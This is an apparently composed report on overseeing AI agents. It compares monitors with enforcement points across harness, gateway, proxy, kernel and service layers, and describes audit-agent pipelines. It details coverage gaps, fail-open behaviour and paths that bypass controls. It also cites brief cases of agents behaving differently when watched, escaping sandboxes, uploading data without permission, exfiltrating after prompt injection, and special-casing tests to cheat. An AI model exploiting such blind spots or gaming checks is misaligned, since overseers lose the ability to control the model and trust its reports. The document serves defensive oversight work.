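# Monitoring versus enforcement in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

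## What it means to watch an agent and what it means to stop it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on other systems. It may search a company's files, change a program's source code, send e-mail or move money, often with no person present. The people who deploy such agents oversee them in two ways. Monitoring means observing and reporting what the agent does, without being able to stop it. Enforcement means adding a component that must allow an action before it can take effect. Many products do some of each, and their names (guardrail, hook, firewall, supervisor) rarely make clear which one a buyer is getting.

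The difference between monitoring and enforcement matters most when an action cannot be undone. A monitor may accurately report a wrong payment only after the money has gone. A component that can block payments prevents that loss, but it can also block a correct payment and leave a supplier waiting.

### One payment, from the model to the bank

A company might use an agent to pay its invoices. Each morning the agent reads the new invoices, compares them with the company's purchase orders and pays the ones that match. One of the invoices is for 4,200 euros of office chairs.

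The model itself cannot pay anybody, because all it produces is text. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, gives the model the invoice and a list of tools, reads what the model produces and carries out the requests it finds there. Each such request is a tool call. This one names the payment tool and fills in the supplier's account number and the amount. What follows is a short chain of events:

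1. The model outputs the tool call. Nothing has happened outside the harness yet.
2. The harness reads the call and prepares to run the payment tool.
3. The tool sends a payment instruction to the bank with the company's credentials.
4. The bank checks the instruction, moves the money and returns a reference number.
5. The harness hands the reference number to the model and writes the call and its result into the agent log, which is the harness's account of the run.

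A monitor could copy data at almost any point in this chain. It could copy the tool call as the harness receives it, the instruction as it leaves for the bank, the log entry, or the line on the bank statement. Enforcement is possible at fewer points. The harness can refuse the payment in step 2, a separate gateway that holds the credentials can refuse it in step 3, and the bank can refuse it in step 4 before moving the money. Once the money has moved, it is too late to refuse the payment, and somebody has to ask for the money back.

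Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example of a refusal inside the harness. Users can attach a script, called a hook, which the harness runs before it runs a tool. In the example, the model issues a command to delete a directory. The harness passes the command to the script, which finds a forbidden pattern and returns "deny". The harness then drops the call and shows the model the reason. This stops one action, but the agent keeps working. If the script had returned nothing, the call would still have had to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. A similar script for the invoice agent might refuse any payment to an account number missing from the supplier register.

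### Four questions to ask of any check

Whatever a product calls itself, four questions place it:

- Does the action wait for the check?
- Can the checker change anything?
- What happens to the agent when the checker fails?
- When does a person learn of the problem?

For a pure monitor the answers are that the action does not wait, the checker can change nothing, the agent carries on if the checker fails, and people learn afterwards. For an enforcement point the action waits and the checker can refuse it. Its failure either halts the action or lets it through unchecked, depending on how somebody configured it, and a person may learn of the problem before any harm occurs. (The *reference monitor* of computer security is, in spite of its name, an enforcement point.)

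Holding a tool call until it has been checked delays the agent, but a simple automatic check adds very little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) reports measurements of Aegis, a program that sits between the model's tool call and its execution. Aegis scans the arguments of each call, applies the operator's policies and returns one of three decisions: allow, block, or pending, which holds the call for a human reviewer. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically needs between 1 and 30 seconds to produce its output, so nobody would notice the added delay. These figures exclude human review, and a pending call waits for as long as the reviewer takes. OpenAI describes a similar approval mode for its own agent software, in which the run pauses until a person approves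 or rejects the call. An automatic check that consults a second language model could also add seconds rather than milliseconds.

A checker's power depends on its permissions, which its usual behaviour may not reveal. Suppose the company installs a hook that writes every payment to a file and never denies one. The hook looks like a monitor, but an edit to its script could make it block every payment. A program that can only view the bank account could never do that, however alarming the payments became. Mistakes also do more harm when a checker can block actions. Nian and colleagues report that, in tests on 500 harmless calls, Aegis had a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. A false positive from a monitor gives somebody a pointless alert to read, whereas one from an enforcement point leaves the chairs unpaid until somebody sorts the matter out.

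Demonstrations show the checker working, so it is easy to overlook what happens when it fails. If a monitor crashes, the invoice agent keeps paying, and the only symptom may be an absence of alerts, which is also normal when nothing is wrong. The designer of an enforcement point has to choose in advance whether it fails closed, refusing every action until it works again, or fails open, letting every action pass. Claude Code does both, depending on the fault. If a hook relies on an outside tool server that is not connected or returns an error, the model's call goes ahead. If the server replies but the harness cannot read the reply, the harness refuses the call. An operator who has tested only the second fault could easily believe that the check always fails closed. Anthropic advises users to put hard prohibitions in the permission system, because the filter that selects which commands trigger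 a hook is best-effort.

A monitor depends most on the person who receives its reports, because a report protects no one unless somebody reads it. The detection lag, which is the time between a harmful action and when someone able to respond learns of it, can be long in ordinary use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, found that its participants rarely watched an agent in real time. They delegated small tasks, glanced at the run or didn't watch at all, and reviewed the output at the end. When they did notice trouble during a run, they noticed it through indirect signs such as an abnormally long running time.

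Reviewing an agent's output afterwards is often reasonable for code, because a developer can throw away a bad change before anyone uses it. The invoice agent has no draft stage, so the bank has already paid by the time anyone reviews its output. Nian and colleagues build their argument on a similar case, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an e-mail that discloses too much. The problem comes to light only when the recipient reports it the next day. Enforcement relies less on human attention, because a rule can block a payment overnight and a person can read about it in the morning.

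### Taps and in-line devices

Network engineers distinguished monitoring from enforcement long before anyone deployed a language model. A network tap connects to a cable and copies everything that crosses it. A passive sensor reads the copy, and the traffic itself never passes through the sensor. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, defines an intrusion detection system as software that automates the detection of intrusions. Such a system analyses traffic or other records of activity for signs of an attack and reports what it finds. According to the bulletin, an intrusion prevention system can do all of this and can also attempt to stop an incident.

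A device can reliably stop traffic only if it sits in line, where the traffic must pass through it. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* gives the ability to block as the main reason for placing a sensor there, but says passive sensors are more common. A passive sensor analyzes copies of the traffic, so if it can't keep up, it drops some copies and may miss an attack, but the network is unaffected. An overloaded in-line sensor delays or drops the traffic itself, unless its owner has configured it to let some through with little or no analysis. Some sensors also have a simulation mode, in which they block nothing and record what they would have blocked. This lets an administrator find mistaken blocks before they cause harm, but the sensor only monitors while in this mode.

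The vocabulary carries over to agents better than the methods do. NIST never completed its planned revision of the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), the full document behind the bulletin. It retired a 2012 draft, explaining that the comments on it no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threat models. The methods also have a more basic limit. A network sensor works in large part by recognising known attack patterns and malformed traffic, but a wrong payment by the invoice agent is a well-formed message from an authorised sender. To find the error, a checker needs the invoice and the purchase order, neither of which appears in the traffic to the bank.

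### Read-only, non-blocking and independent

Descriptions of monitors tend to conflate three properties. A monitor is read-only if it has no permission to change or stop the agent, non-blocking if the agent does not wait for its result, and independent if the observed party neither runs it nor writes its records. Each property can occur without the other two, but a tap that feeds a sensor run by an outside firm has all three, which may be why people treat them as one.

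OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a check that is non-blocking but neither read-only nor independent. An input guardrail examines the user's request and, by default, runs at the same time as the model. It isn't read-only because it halts the run if it finds a problem, and it isn't independent because it runs inside the developer's own program. The documentation warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail trips. Developers can change one setting to make the model wait for the same check. OpenAI's guide recommends waiting when starting the agent carries too much cost or risk, and running in parallel when speed matters more. If somebody tells the invoice agent to pay everything in a suspicious folder, a parallel guardrail might trip after the first payment has been sent.

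Suppose the invoice agent's harness copies each tool call to a file and waits for the disk to confirm before going on. This check is read-only, so it has no authority to refuse a payment, but every payment waits for it, and it belongs to the harness whose activity it records. It can also stop the agent by accident, because payments stop if the disk fills up and no confirmation comes.

The bank's fraud check is independent because the bank runs it on its own systems. It is also blocking, because the payment waits for it, and not read-only, because it can reject the payment.

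Confusing monitoring with enforcement leads to false comfort, especially when someone cites "read-only" as a reason to trust a monitor's reports. A monitor that only reads the agent log cannot interfere with payments, which is a real advantage. But the harness wrote the log. If the harness failed to record a payment, the monitor has no entry to check and will report no problem. Only a record from another party, such as the bank's count of payments, can reveal the omission.

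### A monitor that can trigger a shutdown

Some checks fall between monitoring and enforcement. The agent does not wait for them, but their findings can end the run. Passive network sensors have long had a crude version of this. When a sensor detects an attack, it can send both ends of the connection a forged message to close it. The message often arrives too late, because the attack is already on its way while the sensor receives and analyses the traffic and sends its message across the network.

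Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a modern form of monitoring, called silent monitoring, for testing agents before their release. The monitor receives records of tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the agent, alter its inputs or rewards, or store findings where the agent could read them, because an agent that detects monitoring may change its behaviour. The findings go to a human evaluator. If they meet a stopping condition that the evaluators set beforehand, separate controls shut the run down without waiting for the agent to respond, so the system as a whole is not read-only, although the monitor is.

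Suppose the invoice agent makes three payments a minute and has started sending them all to a fraudster's account. The monitor receives a copy of the first bad payment, and two minutes later the controls revoke the agent's access to the bank. By then, about six more payments have gone out. In general, with *r* harmful payments a minute and a delay of *L* minutes before the stop takes hold, the company loses about 1 + *rL* payments. A faster monitor reduces *rL*, which saves a lot of money if the agent would otherwise have run all night. But even an instant monitor can't prevent the first loss, because it only receives a copy of a payment that is already under way.

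There are apparent exceptions. If the bank holds outgoing payments until the evening, a shutdown at noon can still cancel the first one. But the hold is what makes the payment wait, and with it the monitor becomes part of a slow enforcement point. A monitor may also catch a preparatory step, such as a change to a supplier's account number, before any money moves. This works only for harms that are preceded by visible steps.

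Stopping the agent may not stop what it has started, either. Lu points out that an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or launched a program that keeps running without it. A program could even be set to start when the agent's regular signal stops. If the invoice agent has scheduled a payment for Friday, the payment will go out on Friday even if the agent no longer exists. Lu therefore asks for a protected record of everything each agent has started, so that the shutdown can cancel pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Lu also asks for a separate verifier to check whether anything is still running. Even a complete shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's systems.

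During a test, it can be useful to delay stopping an agent. If it has escaped an inner sandbox but remains inside a controlled environment, evaluators may want to see what it tries next. Lu's design lets them watch until the activity threatens real systems, exceeds the agreed limits or becomes impossible to monitor properly. An agent with access to a real bank account is not contained in this way. For deployed systems, Lu calls for controls that prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm, followed by suspension or shutdown if the risk is severe or urgent enough.

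## Where an observer can be placed and what it can see

The conclusions that a monitor's reports can support depend on where it copies the invoice agent's activity. A copy of the tool call shows what the model asked for, but the bank statement is needed to find out what happened to the money. There are five usual places to observe an agent: inside the harness, at a gateway between the harness and its tools, at a proxy on the traffic between the harness and the model, in the operating system's kernel, and at the service that receives the action. They differ in what a monitor can record there, what it misses and who could alter the record afterwards.

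### Inside the harness

The harness is the easiest place to record an agent, because it handles both the model's text and the tool calls. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool that attaches a logging extension, hidden from the agent, to a harness. The extension records everything the harness sends to the model in each call, every tool call, every use of the agent's stored memories and every file change in its workspace. Someone trying to understand the payment for the chairs could use this log to read the exact text the model had received when it asked for the payment. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a lighter method, in which a wrapper around each tool records the tool's name, arguments and result, along with the time.

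The log holds much less about what happens after the harness hands over a call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compared harness logs with operating system records. In one run, an agent checking a bibliography executed a short piece of code, which the harness logged as a single action. The operating system recorded 35 connections to a citation database, all to look up seven titles. The harness log did contain the code in that case. When an agent runs a ready-made script, the log holds the command that started it and whatever the script printed, but not the files it read or the computers it contacted.

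The log also doesn't prove that the program received the call as the model wrote it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced commands through the five hand-overs between the harness and the program that finally acts. Any of these can change a command, for instance by stripping quotation marks or cutting off a long argument. In production sessions on Windows computers, Claude Code's command tool changed 12.0 per cent of the commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Those are the commands most at risk, so the rate for all tool calls would be lower. A log that holds only the original command and its result makes the model look responsible for failures. Judgements based on such logs attributed 95.1 per cent of the failures in production to the model, although the hand-overs had caused more than half of them.

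Anyone who controls the harness can alter its log, and sometimes the agent can too. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, the process being audited writes the transcript to files that its own tools can modify. Protected storage prevents later edits, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) warns that it cannot show that the harness captured every event or that the recorded actions match what happened.

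### At a gateway between the harness and the tools

A gateway is a separate program that receives tool calls from the harness and forwards them to the tools. It can record the full content of each call. For the chairs, that is the name of the payment tool, the supplier's account number and the amount. Many gateways also apply a policy and refuse some calls. If the company runs the gateway under a different account from the harness, the harness cannot edit the gateway's record, although the gateway's administrators can.

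The gateway records only what passes through it, so it misses any tools the harness runs on its own machine and any network connections opened directly by a program the agent starts. It also receives each call without the conversation that led to it. It can record a payment of 4,200 euros to an account, but the record doesn't show why the model chose that account unless the harness also sends the invoice.

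### On the traffic between the harness and the model

A proxy on this traffic copies each request to the model and each reply. The harness usually resends the earlier conversation with every request, including the results of past tool calls, so the proxy collects much of what TRACE collects, but from outside the harness. An investigator can use this record to find out what the model had been told when it asked for a payment. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the investigator may not be able to read all of it.

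The proxy has only a second-hand record of what the tools did. It contains the model's request for a payment and, later, the harness's statement that the payment succeeded. If that statement is false, the proxy still records it as the harness sent it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, therefore recorded on both sides of the harness, capturing messages on the model side and actions on the environment side. The proxy also misses the result of the last tool call in a run, because the harness never sends it back to the model.

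As with the gateway, whoever runs the proxy could change its record. The record may also be incomplete. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with separate proxies for tool traffic and model traffic. By default it fails open, so an error in the recorder leaves a gap in the record while the agent keeps running.

### In the operating-system kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. A sensor in the kernel can record these calls whether they come from the harness, a tool or a script the agent has just written. On Linux, such sensors commonly use eBPF, a technique for running small programs inside the kernel. Before running each of these programs, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't.

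Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor on this technique. It needs no change to the agent or the harness, and it works in four steps:

1. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that a program calls to encrypt and decrypt its network traffic. The probes copy the text sent to the model just before encryption and the reply just after decryption. Replies often arrive in fragments, which AgentSight puts back together.
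2. Other probes record system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a connection being made. Each time the agent's process starts another, AgentSight adds the new one to a family tree. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree, since a busy machine produces far too many to keep.
3. A program outside the kernel links the two streams. It asks whether the process that acted descends from the agent, whether the action came shortly after a reply from the model (within 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the system call.
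4. AgentSight passes the linked record to a second language model, with instructions to examine it as a security analyst would. That model writes an assessment and gives a confidence score. The agent doesn't wait for it.

AgentSight gets the model's text from the encryption library and system events from the kernel. It combines two of the five positions, and most of the difficulty is in joining them.

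The AgentSight paper reports an average overhead of less than 3 per cent across three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. The agent took 3.4 per cent longer to study a code repository, 4.9 per cent longer to write code and 0.4 per cent longer to compile a program. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each, and found overheads of 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 per cent. The overhead looks small in both studies, but neither has enough runs to measure it precisely. Bühler and colleagues ran each of 12 tasks ten times with their own system-level monitoring tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference. In 8 of the 12 comparisons the median run was faster with monitoring, which can only be chance, as the time an agent takes varies a great deal even on the same task.

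Zheng and colleagues demonstrated AgentSight in three case studies. In the first, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program, and a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score and flagged the mismatch between the agent's actions and its task. In the second, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, AgentSight followed six coding agents working together, reduced their activity to 3,153 events and showed that some agents were waiting for others to release files. These cases show that the linked record can explain different kinds of trouble. Zheng and colleagues did not test the second model on a set of harmless runs, so it is unclear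 how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

Bao and colleagues identify two limits in how AgentSight joins its streams. It follows only the agent's process and its descendants, so it can miss what an unrelated program later does because of something the agent left behind. The time window also fails when the effect comes hours after the model's reply. Their system, AgentLoupe, instead attaches a label to each file or connection the agent touches, and another process that uses the file picks up the label. This added 4.5 to 8.0 per cent to the running time. They tested it on two case studies and have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or not far enough.

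An agent with ordinary user rights cannot normally rewrite what a kernel sensor records, but an administrator of the machine can switch the sensor off or delete its files. The record is therefore independent of the harness but not of the company that runs both the harness and the sensor. The sensor also records activity on only one machine. If the payment tool runs on a server elsewhere, a sensor on the agent's computer records the connection to that server but not what the server does next.

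### At the service that receives the action

The bank has the best evidence of what happened to the money. Its statement lists each payment with the amount, the receiving account, the time and a reference number, and neither the agent nor the company can edit the bank's copy. The statement also includes payments missing from the agent log, including any that a script made without a tool call.

The statement doesn't show why the agent paid. It also omits payments the harness refused, since they never reached the bank, and everything the agent did elsewhere. If a clerk and the agent use the same credentials, the bank may not be able to tell their payments apart. A company that wants to use the statement as a check on the agent should therefore give the agent its own credentials.

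Some actions, such as deleting a file from the company's computer, involve no outside service that could share a record. Where such a record exists, it may cover only part of the agent's work. Dai and colleagues obtained a model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs. The operator of those runs could not have altered the copies, so they are strong evidence of what passed between the harness and the model, but they are weak evidence of what the tools did.

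### How much of an agent's activity passes a given point

Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that a given monitor or enforcement point can see. Vendors seldom publish it, and it can't be calculated from a control's own log, which contains only the actions that reached the control. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) is an attempt to measure coverage against an outside record. It lists 15 action paths, or routes by which a model's decision can turn into an effect, and eight placements for a control. The placements include a baseline with no control, several arrangements of gateways, checks inside the harness and a control in the kernel.

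For each combination of path and placement, an action should have one of three outcomes. It is checked if it crosses a point where the control evaluates it, bypassed if it takes effect without crossing one, and prevented if something outside the control's policy blocks it, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections. In some combinations, the outcome depends on how the company has connected the system's parts. "Checked" means only that the control could evaluate the action, and its evaluation may be wrong.

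To test this, guardscope replays a fixed list of 15 actions through an agent harness, with no language model involved, so that every run contains the same actions. It first sends one action that the control must refuse, and starts counting only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. Otherwise a control that hadn't finished starting up would look like one with poor coverage. A separate eBPF sensor records kernel events, which guardscope compares with the control's decision records. If an action left a trace in the kernel but has no decision record, guardscope counts it as bypassed. If the control recorded a refusal, guardscope accepts it only if the action's usual trace is missing from the kernel record.

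The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so most of guardscope's table comes from analysis, not measurement. For four of the placements, the table below shows the number of paths each should check, regardless of wiring, alongside the results of the runs.

| Placement of the control | Paths it should check, of 15 | What it checked in the runs | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 | Network tool calls only | Full content of the call |
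| Gateway carrying all traffic to tool servers | 3 | Network and local tool calls | Full content of the call |
| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | Network and local tool calls | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 | Seven actions, none of them a tool call | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A control in the kernel could observe 13 of the paths, including the ones that tool calls take. But when Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a research system that enforces rules in the kernel, it missed all seven tool calls in the list and one direct network message. It missed them because a kernel control observes only the kinds of system call for which its developers have written a probe. Toyoda and colleagues say their runs confirm the analysis, but for the kernel that is true only if one treats 13 as the maximum a well-equipped control might reach.

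The gateways and the harness controls behaved as predicted. In the run that combined the harness's permission rules with a gateway, the two controls checked every tool call, but the other eight actions, which were file writes, new processes, direct network connections and reads of stored credentials, took effect unchecked. Adding a network filter to the simplest gateway blocked two of the direct connections, and the kernel sensor confirmed that they never went out. A second harness gave identical counts when run with the simplest gateway and no filter, which suggests that the result depends more on placement than on the particular product.

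In theory, an observer placed anywhere outside the kernel would miss five of the paths. Broadly, these paths involve effects that don't begin with an ordinary tool call, or that are carried out by another program or a longer-lived one. No combination of gateways and harness checks closes these gaps, because they all monitor the same stream of calls. Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products and found that most use the placements with narrower coverage, although they based most of that classification on documentation and source code rather than on running the products.

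The number of paths a control checks can understate or overstate its usefulness. The simplest gateway checks only one of the 15 paths, but it covers every payment if the invoice agent can reach the bank only through that gateway. A control that checks 13 paths is a poor choice for a company whose losses would all occur on a path it doesn't check. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models, starting from the harnesses they knew.

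### Content or coverage

The positions with the widest coverage record the least about what an action means. A gateway has the full content of the calls that pass through it but no record of other activity. A kernel sensor records nearly everything that processes do on the machine, but as file names, addresses and process numbers, mixed with the activity of programs unrelated to the agent. It can show that a process opened an invoice and then connected to a server, but not whether the amount on the invoice was right.

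The rules that people write for their agents give a rough idea of how much this matters. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the kernel control in the guardscope tests, examines 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. A single system event is enough to judge 29 per cent of the rules, and a sequence of events is enough for another 16 per cent. A further 38 per cent concern the contents of files, which a kernel sensor doesn't read, and the remaining 17 per cent concern matters such as reasoning and style. So a kernel sensor could help to judge fewer than half of the rules, even in software projects, where much of the work is running commands. The share would probably be lower for an agent that pays invoices, because nearly every rule about a payment concerns its content.

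People who work from system-level records have the same problem. Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three of its runs. Two reviewers read reports of the commands, files and network addresses involved, and in 16 cases (18 per cent) they found activity unrelated to the task, all of which tests of the final result had missed. But whenever the purpose of a run was unclear, the reviewers went back to the harness log. Even so, some of their verdicts are debatable. One flagged run was the bibliography check, in which the agent had turned to a general web search after the citation database failed to settle the matter.

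Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool sits behind a gateway, and the agent can also run scripts on the company's computer. The agent pays the 4,200 euros to an account that doesn't belong to the chair supplier, and a script it wrote to sort the invoices uploads the supplier list to a public file-sharing site. The gateway's record contains the wrong account number, so a monitor that also has the supplier register could report the error. The record contains nothing about the supplier list, because the upload never passed through the gateway. A kernel sensor records the script opening the list and connecting to an unfamiliar address, but it records the payment only as a connection to the gateway, just as it would a correct payment.

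Bühler and colleagues cite a real case of such an upload, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public site without permission, solely to get a web address that it could cite.

A company that can run two observers should therefore place them at different layers. A second gateway, or a gateway in addition to harness logging, would record more detail about the payment but still miss the upload. In the guardscope runs, the harness controls checked the seven tool calls, and the kernel control checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, although nobody ran that combination. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that combines layers in this way. It traces the system calls of each command the agent issues, sends the network traffic through a proxy, and uses both to infer what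 the agent was doing.

Two records are useful together only if someone can tell which entries belong to the same action. guardscope attaches an identifier to each tool call, and the control repeats it in its decision record. AgentSight has to rely on timing and matching text to link a model's reply to a system event. If the invoice agent requests three payments in the same half-second, timing alone cannot show which request led to which connection. The company also cannot count payments by counting connections, since one connection may carry several payments or only a request for the balance. It needs the bank's own record to know how many payments were made.

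## How a non-blocking audit agent works

The invoice agent may produce thousands of events a day, too many for a person to check, so a company might use an audit agent. An audit agent is a monitor that uses a model, often together with fixed rules, to judge whether another agent's actions fit its task and permissions. If the audit agent is non-blocking, the payment for the chairs goes to the bank while the audit of that event runs separately in five steps: copying, queueing, storing, judging and reporting.

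### Copying the event

This step takes an event in the run, such as a tool call, and produces a record with a fixed set of fields. According to Nian and colleagues, the Aegis program records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision for each call it intercepts. That would be enough to reconstruct the payment for the chairs, but if several agents had passed the request along, it would not show who first made it, because the record lists only the agent that made the call.

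Copying has to be fast because the agent's own program does it. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what programs do. When an operation ends, the program runs the observer's code on the record of that operation, called a span, and waits for the code to return. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification therefore says the code should not block. It also forbids the observer to modify a finished span. In practice, the observer's code puts the span in a queue and returns immediately.

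Some events go unrecorded because someone configured the system not to record them. Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the documentation for a system that runs programs across many computers, describes four levels of detail: nothing, metadata only, metadata and the request, or metadata, the request and the response. At the metadata level, a record of the chairs would show that the agent had used the payment tool at a certain time, but not the account or the amount. Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches an event, so a broad "record nothing" rule near the top of the list overrides a more specific one further down. OpenTelemetry also allows sampling, and one of its examples keeps 10 per cent of the requests to a product page. That rate is reasonable for measuring how fast a website responds, but applied to payments it would leave nine in ten unrecorded.

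### Queueing

The queue absorbs bursts of records, which enter it as the agent works and leave in batches. When Kubernetes sends audit events to an outside service, by default it queues up to 10,000 of them, sends at most 400 at a time and waits no longer than 30 seconds before sending a partial batch. OpenTelemetry's defaults are a queue of 2,048 spans, batches of up to 512 and a delay of 5 seconds. These delays add to the detection lag.

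When the queue is full, the software must either drop records or make the agent wait. Both systems drop records by default. OpenTelemetry's Go source code for the queue, *batch_span_processor.go*, has an option to wait instead. Kubernetes has a blocking mode, in which every response waits until the software has processed the audit event. It also has a stricter blocking mode, in which the request fails if the software cannot log its arrival. The stricter mode is in effect an enforcement point with one rule, that no action may happen without a record. A company might well want that rule for payments, but its recorder would then block the agent.

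A queue can smooth out a burst, but it can't help a judge that is too slow on average. Suppose the invoice agent produces 20 events a minute and the model that judges them takes four seconds for each, so it judges only 15. The backlog grows by five events a minute, which wouldn't look alarming in the first hour but fills a queue of 2,048 in just under seven. By then a new event waits more than two hours for its verdict, and the software starts dropping a quarter of new events.

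The judge's own reasoning can cause the backlog. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a language model read computer logs in real time and looked for faults such as spikes in network delay. It reasoned at such length about unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10 per cent. The researchers fixed this by telling it to consider only resource-use problems and to reason briefly enough to keep up.

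An audit agent can store events before judging them, so that a backlog delays the verdicts but loses no evidence. It can also reduce the model's load by running fixed rules that take little compute on every event and sending only some events to the model, but the model then can't detect anything odd in the rest.

### Storing

Storage turns a stream of records into something that the judge, and perhaps an investigator months later, can search. The main danger is missing context. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight groups of fields for each event. For the chairs, they would hold:

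- the payment the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- the person who approved it, if anyone did
- the instruction the tool actually sent
- the bank's reply
- the documents the agent had relied on
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent that had delegated the task, if there was one

Recording the proposed payment separately from the one sent matters because a call can change on its way to the program that carries it out, as Yang and colleagues found. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers and partly for privacy.

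Separate fields also make the record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs, then searched for the rule check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search on the relevant field returned only the correct match. They wrote both the incidents and the searches, and a plain log is a weak baseline, so the gap would probably be smaller against a mature logging product.

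*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which missing approvals and timestamps limited what an automatic checker could establish. If a company requires a clerk to approve any payment above 4,000 euros before it goes out, an auditor needs a record of both the approval and its time. The paper also recommends recording changes to the agent's memory. For example, a harness often replaces a long conversation with a summary. If the summary of Monday's work omits a supplier's new account number, the agent may pay the old account on Tuesday, and an auditor who has only Tuesday's tool calls cannot tell why.

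More detailed records hold more sensitive data, including account numbers, names and whatever else the agent handled, so the company has to decide who may read them and when to delete them. A read-only auditor cannot move money out of the bank account, but anyone who breaks into its stored records gets a copy of the supplier list.

### Judging

The judge receives stored events and a statement of what the agent is supposed to do, and produces a verdict or a score. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes one method, which starts with an intent specification. This is a structured file that sets out the agent's goal, its forbidden actions, the applicable policies and the conditions that call for extra scrutiny. The invoice agent's file might limit it to paying registered suppliers against matching purchase orders.

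Each tool call then passes through a layer that writes a signed receipt and adds it to a provenance log. The receipt holds an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and a hash of the arguments and of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, but the data cannot be recovered from it. The receipt for the chairs would therefore not show the 4,200 euros, and an auditor with only the receipts could not check the amount. Gupta's audit agents also receive the agent's outputs, which in any real installation would have to include the payment details.

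The audit agents read the log while the main agent keeps working, and they combine three kinds of check. Fixed rules apply the constraints directly, for example by looking up the account number in the supplier register. A statistical classifier, trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, looks for unusual patterns, such as 40 payments in an hour when the agent normally makes ten. A language-based check compares the agent's explanations and actions with its stated goals, and could detect that the invoice is for chairs while the purchase order is for printer paper. The audit agents use several checks because they are unlikely to miss the same things.

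A weighted function combines the three results into an alignment score, and the system raises an alert when the score falls below a threshold. Gupta does not give the weights or the threshold, and a poor choice could let serious violations go unreported. Suppose each check gives a score from 0 to 1, the system takes the plain average and the threshold is 0.5. A payment to an unregistered account scores 0 on the rules check, but it is an ordinary amount at an ordinary hour (0.9) and the agent explains it well (0.8). The average is 0.57, so the system raises no alert. A broken hard rule should therefore trigger an alert regardless of the other scores.

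Gupta tested a version of this design in 150 episodes, with agents built on fairly small models. On average it took 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, against 21.8 seconds for a simple log monitor. The receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85 per cent of episodes, against 73 per cent. The paper's text and table disagree on some other results. The false positive rate is under 7 per cent in the text but 9 per cent in the table, and the time from detection to remedy is about six seconds in the text but 9.2 seconds in the table. The cut in detection time compared with log monitoring is 12.4 per cent in the text, but the table's figures work out at 45 per cent.

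A bigger gap is that Gupta does not report how many violations the system missed. A monitor could have a short average detection time and still miss most violations. The experiments removed whole components, such as all the audit agents together, but never the rules, the classifier or the language check separately, so they can't show whether the three work better together than the best one alone. Gupta also introduces OPERA, a benchmark meant to measure detection of stealthy misbehavior by agents, but reports no results from it. The design is a useful description of how judging could work, but there is little evidence that it works.

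*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compares rules and models more directly. In its coding tasks, the visible tests contradict the specification, so no correct program can pass. An agent that does pass has cheated, usually by writing a special case for the faulty test. A language-model judge caught all 55 such cheats by three Claude models, while fixed rules applied to the host's records caught 27. Each flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The rules missed special cases that did not copy a value from the test, because recognising those requires understanding what the code is for. But in a later pilot the rules, unlike the model, caught an attempted network connection that appeared only in the kernel's counters.

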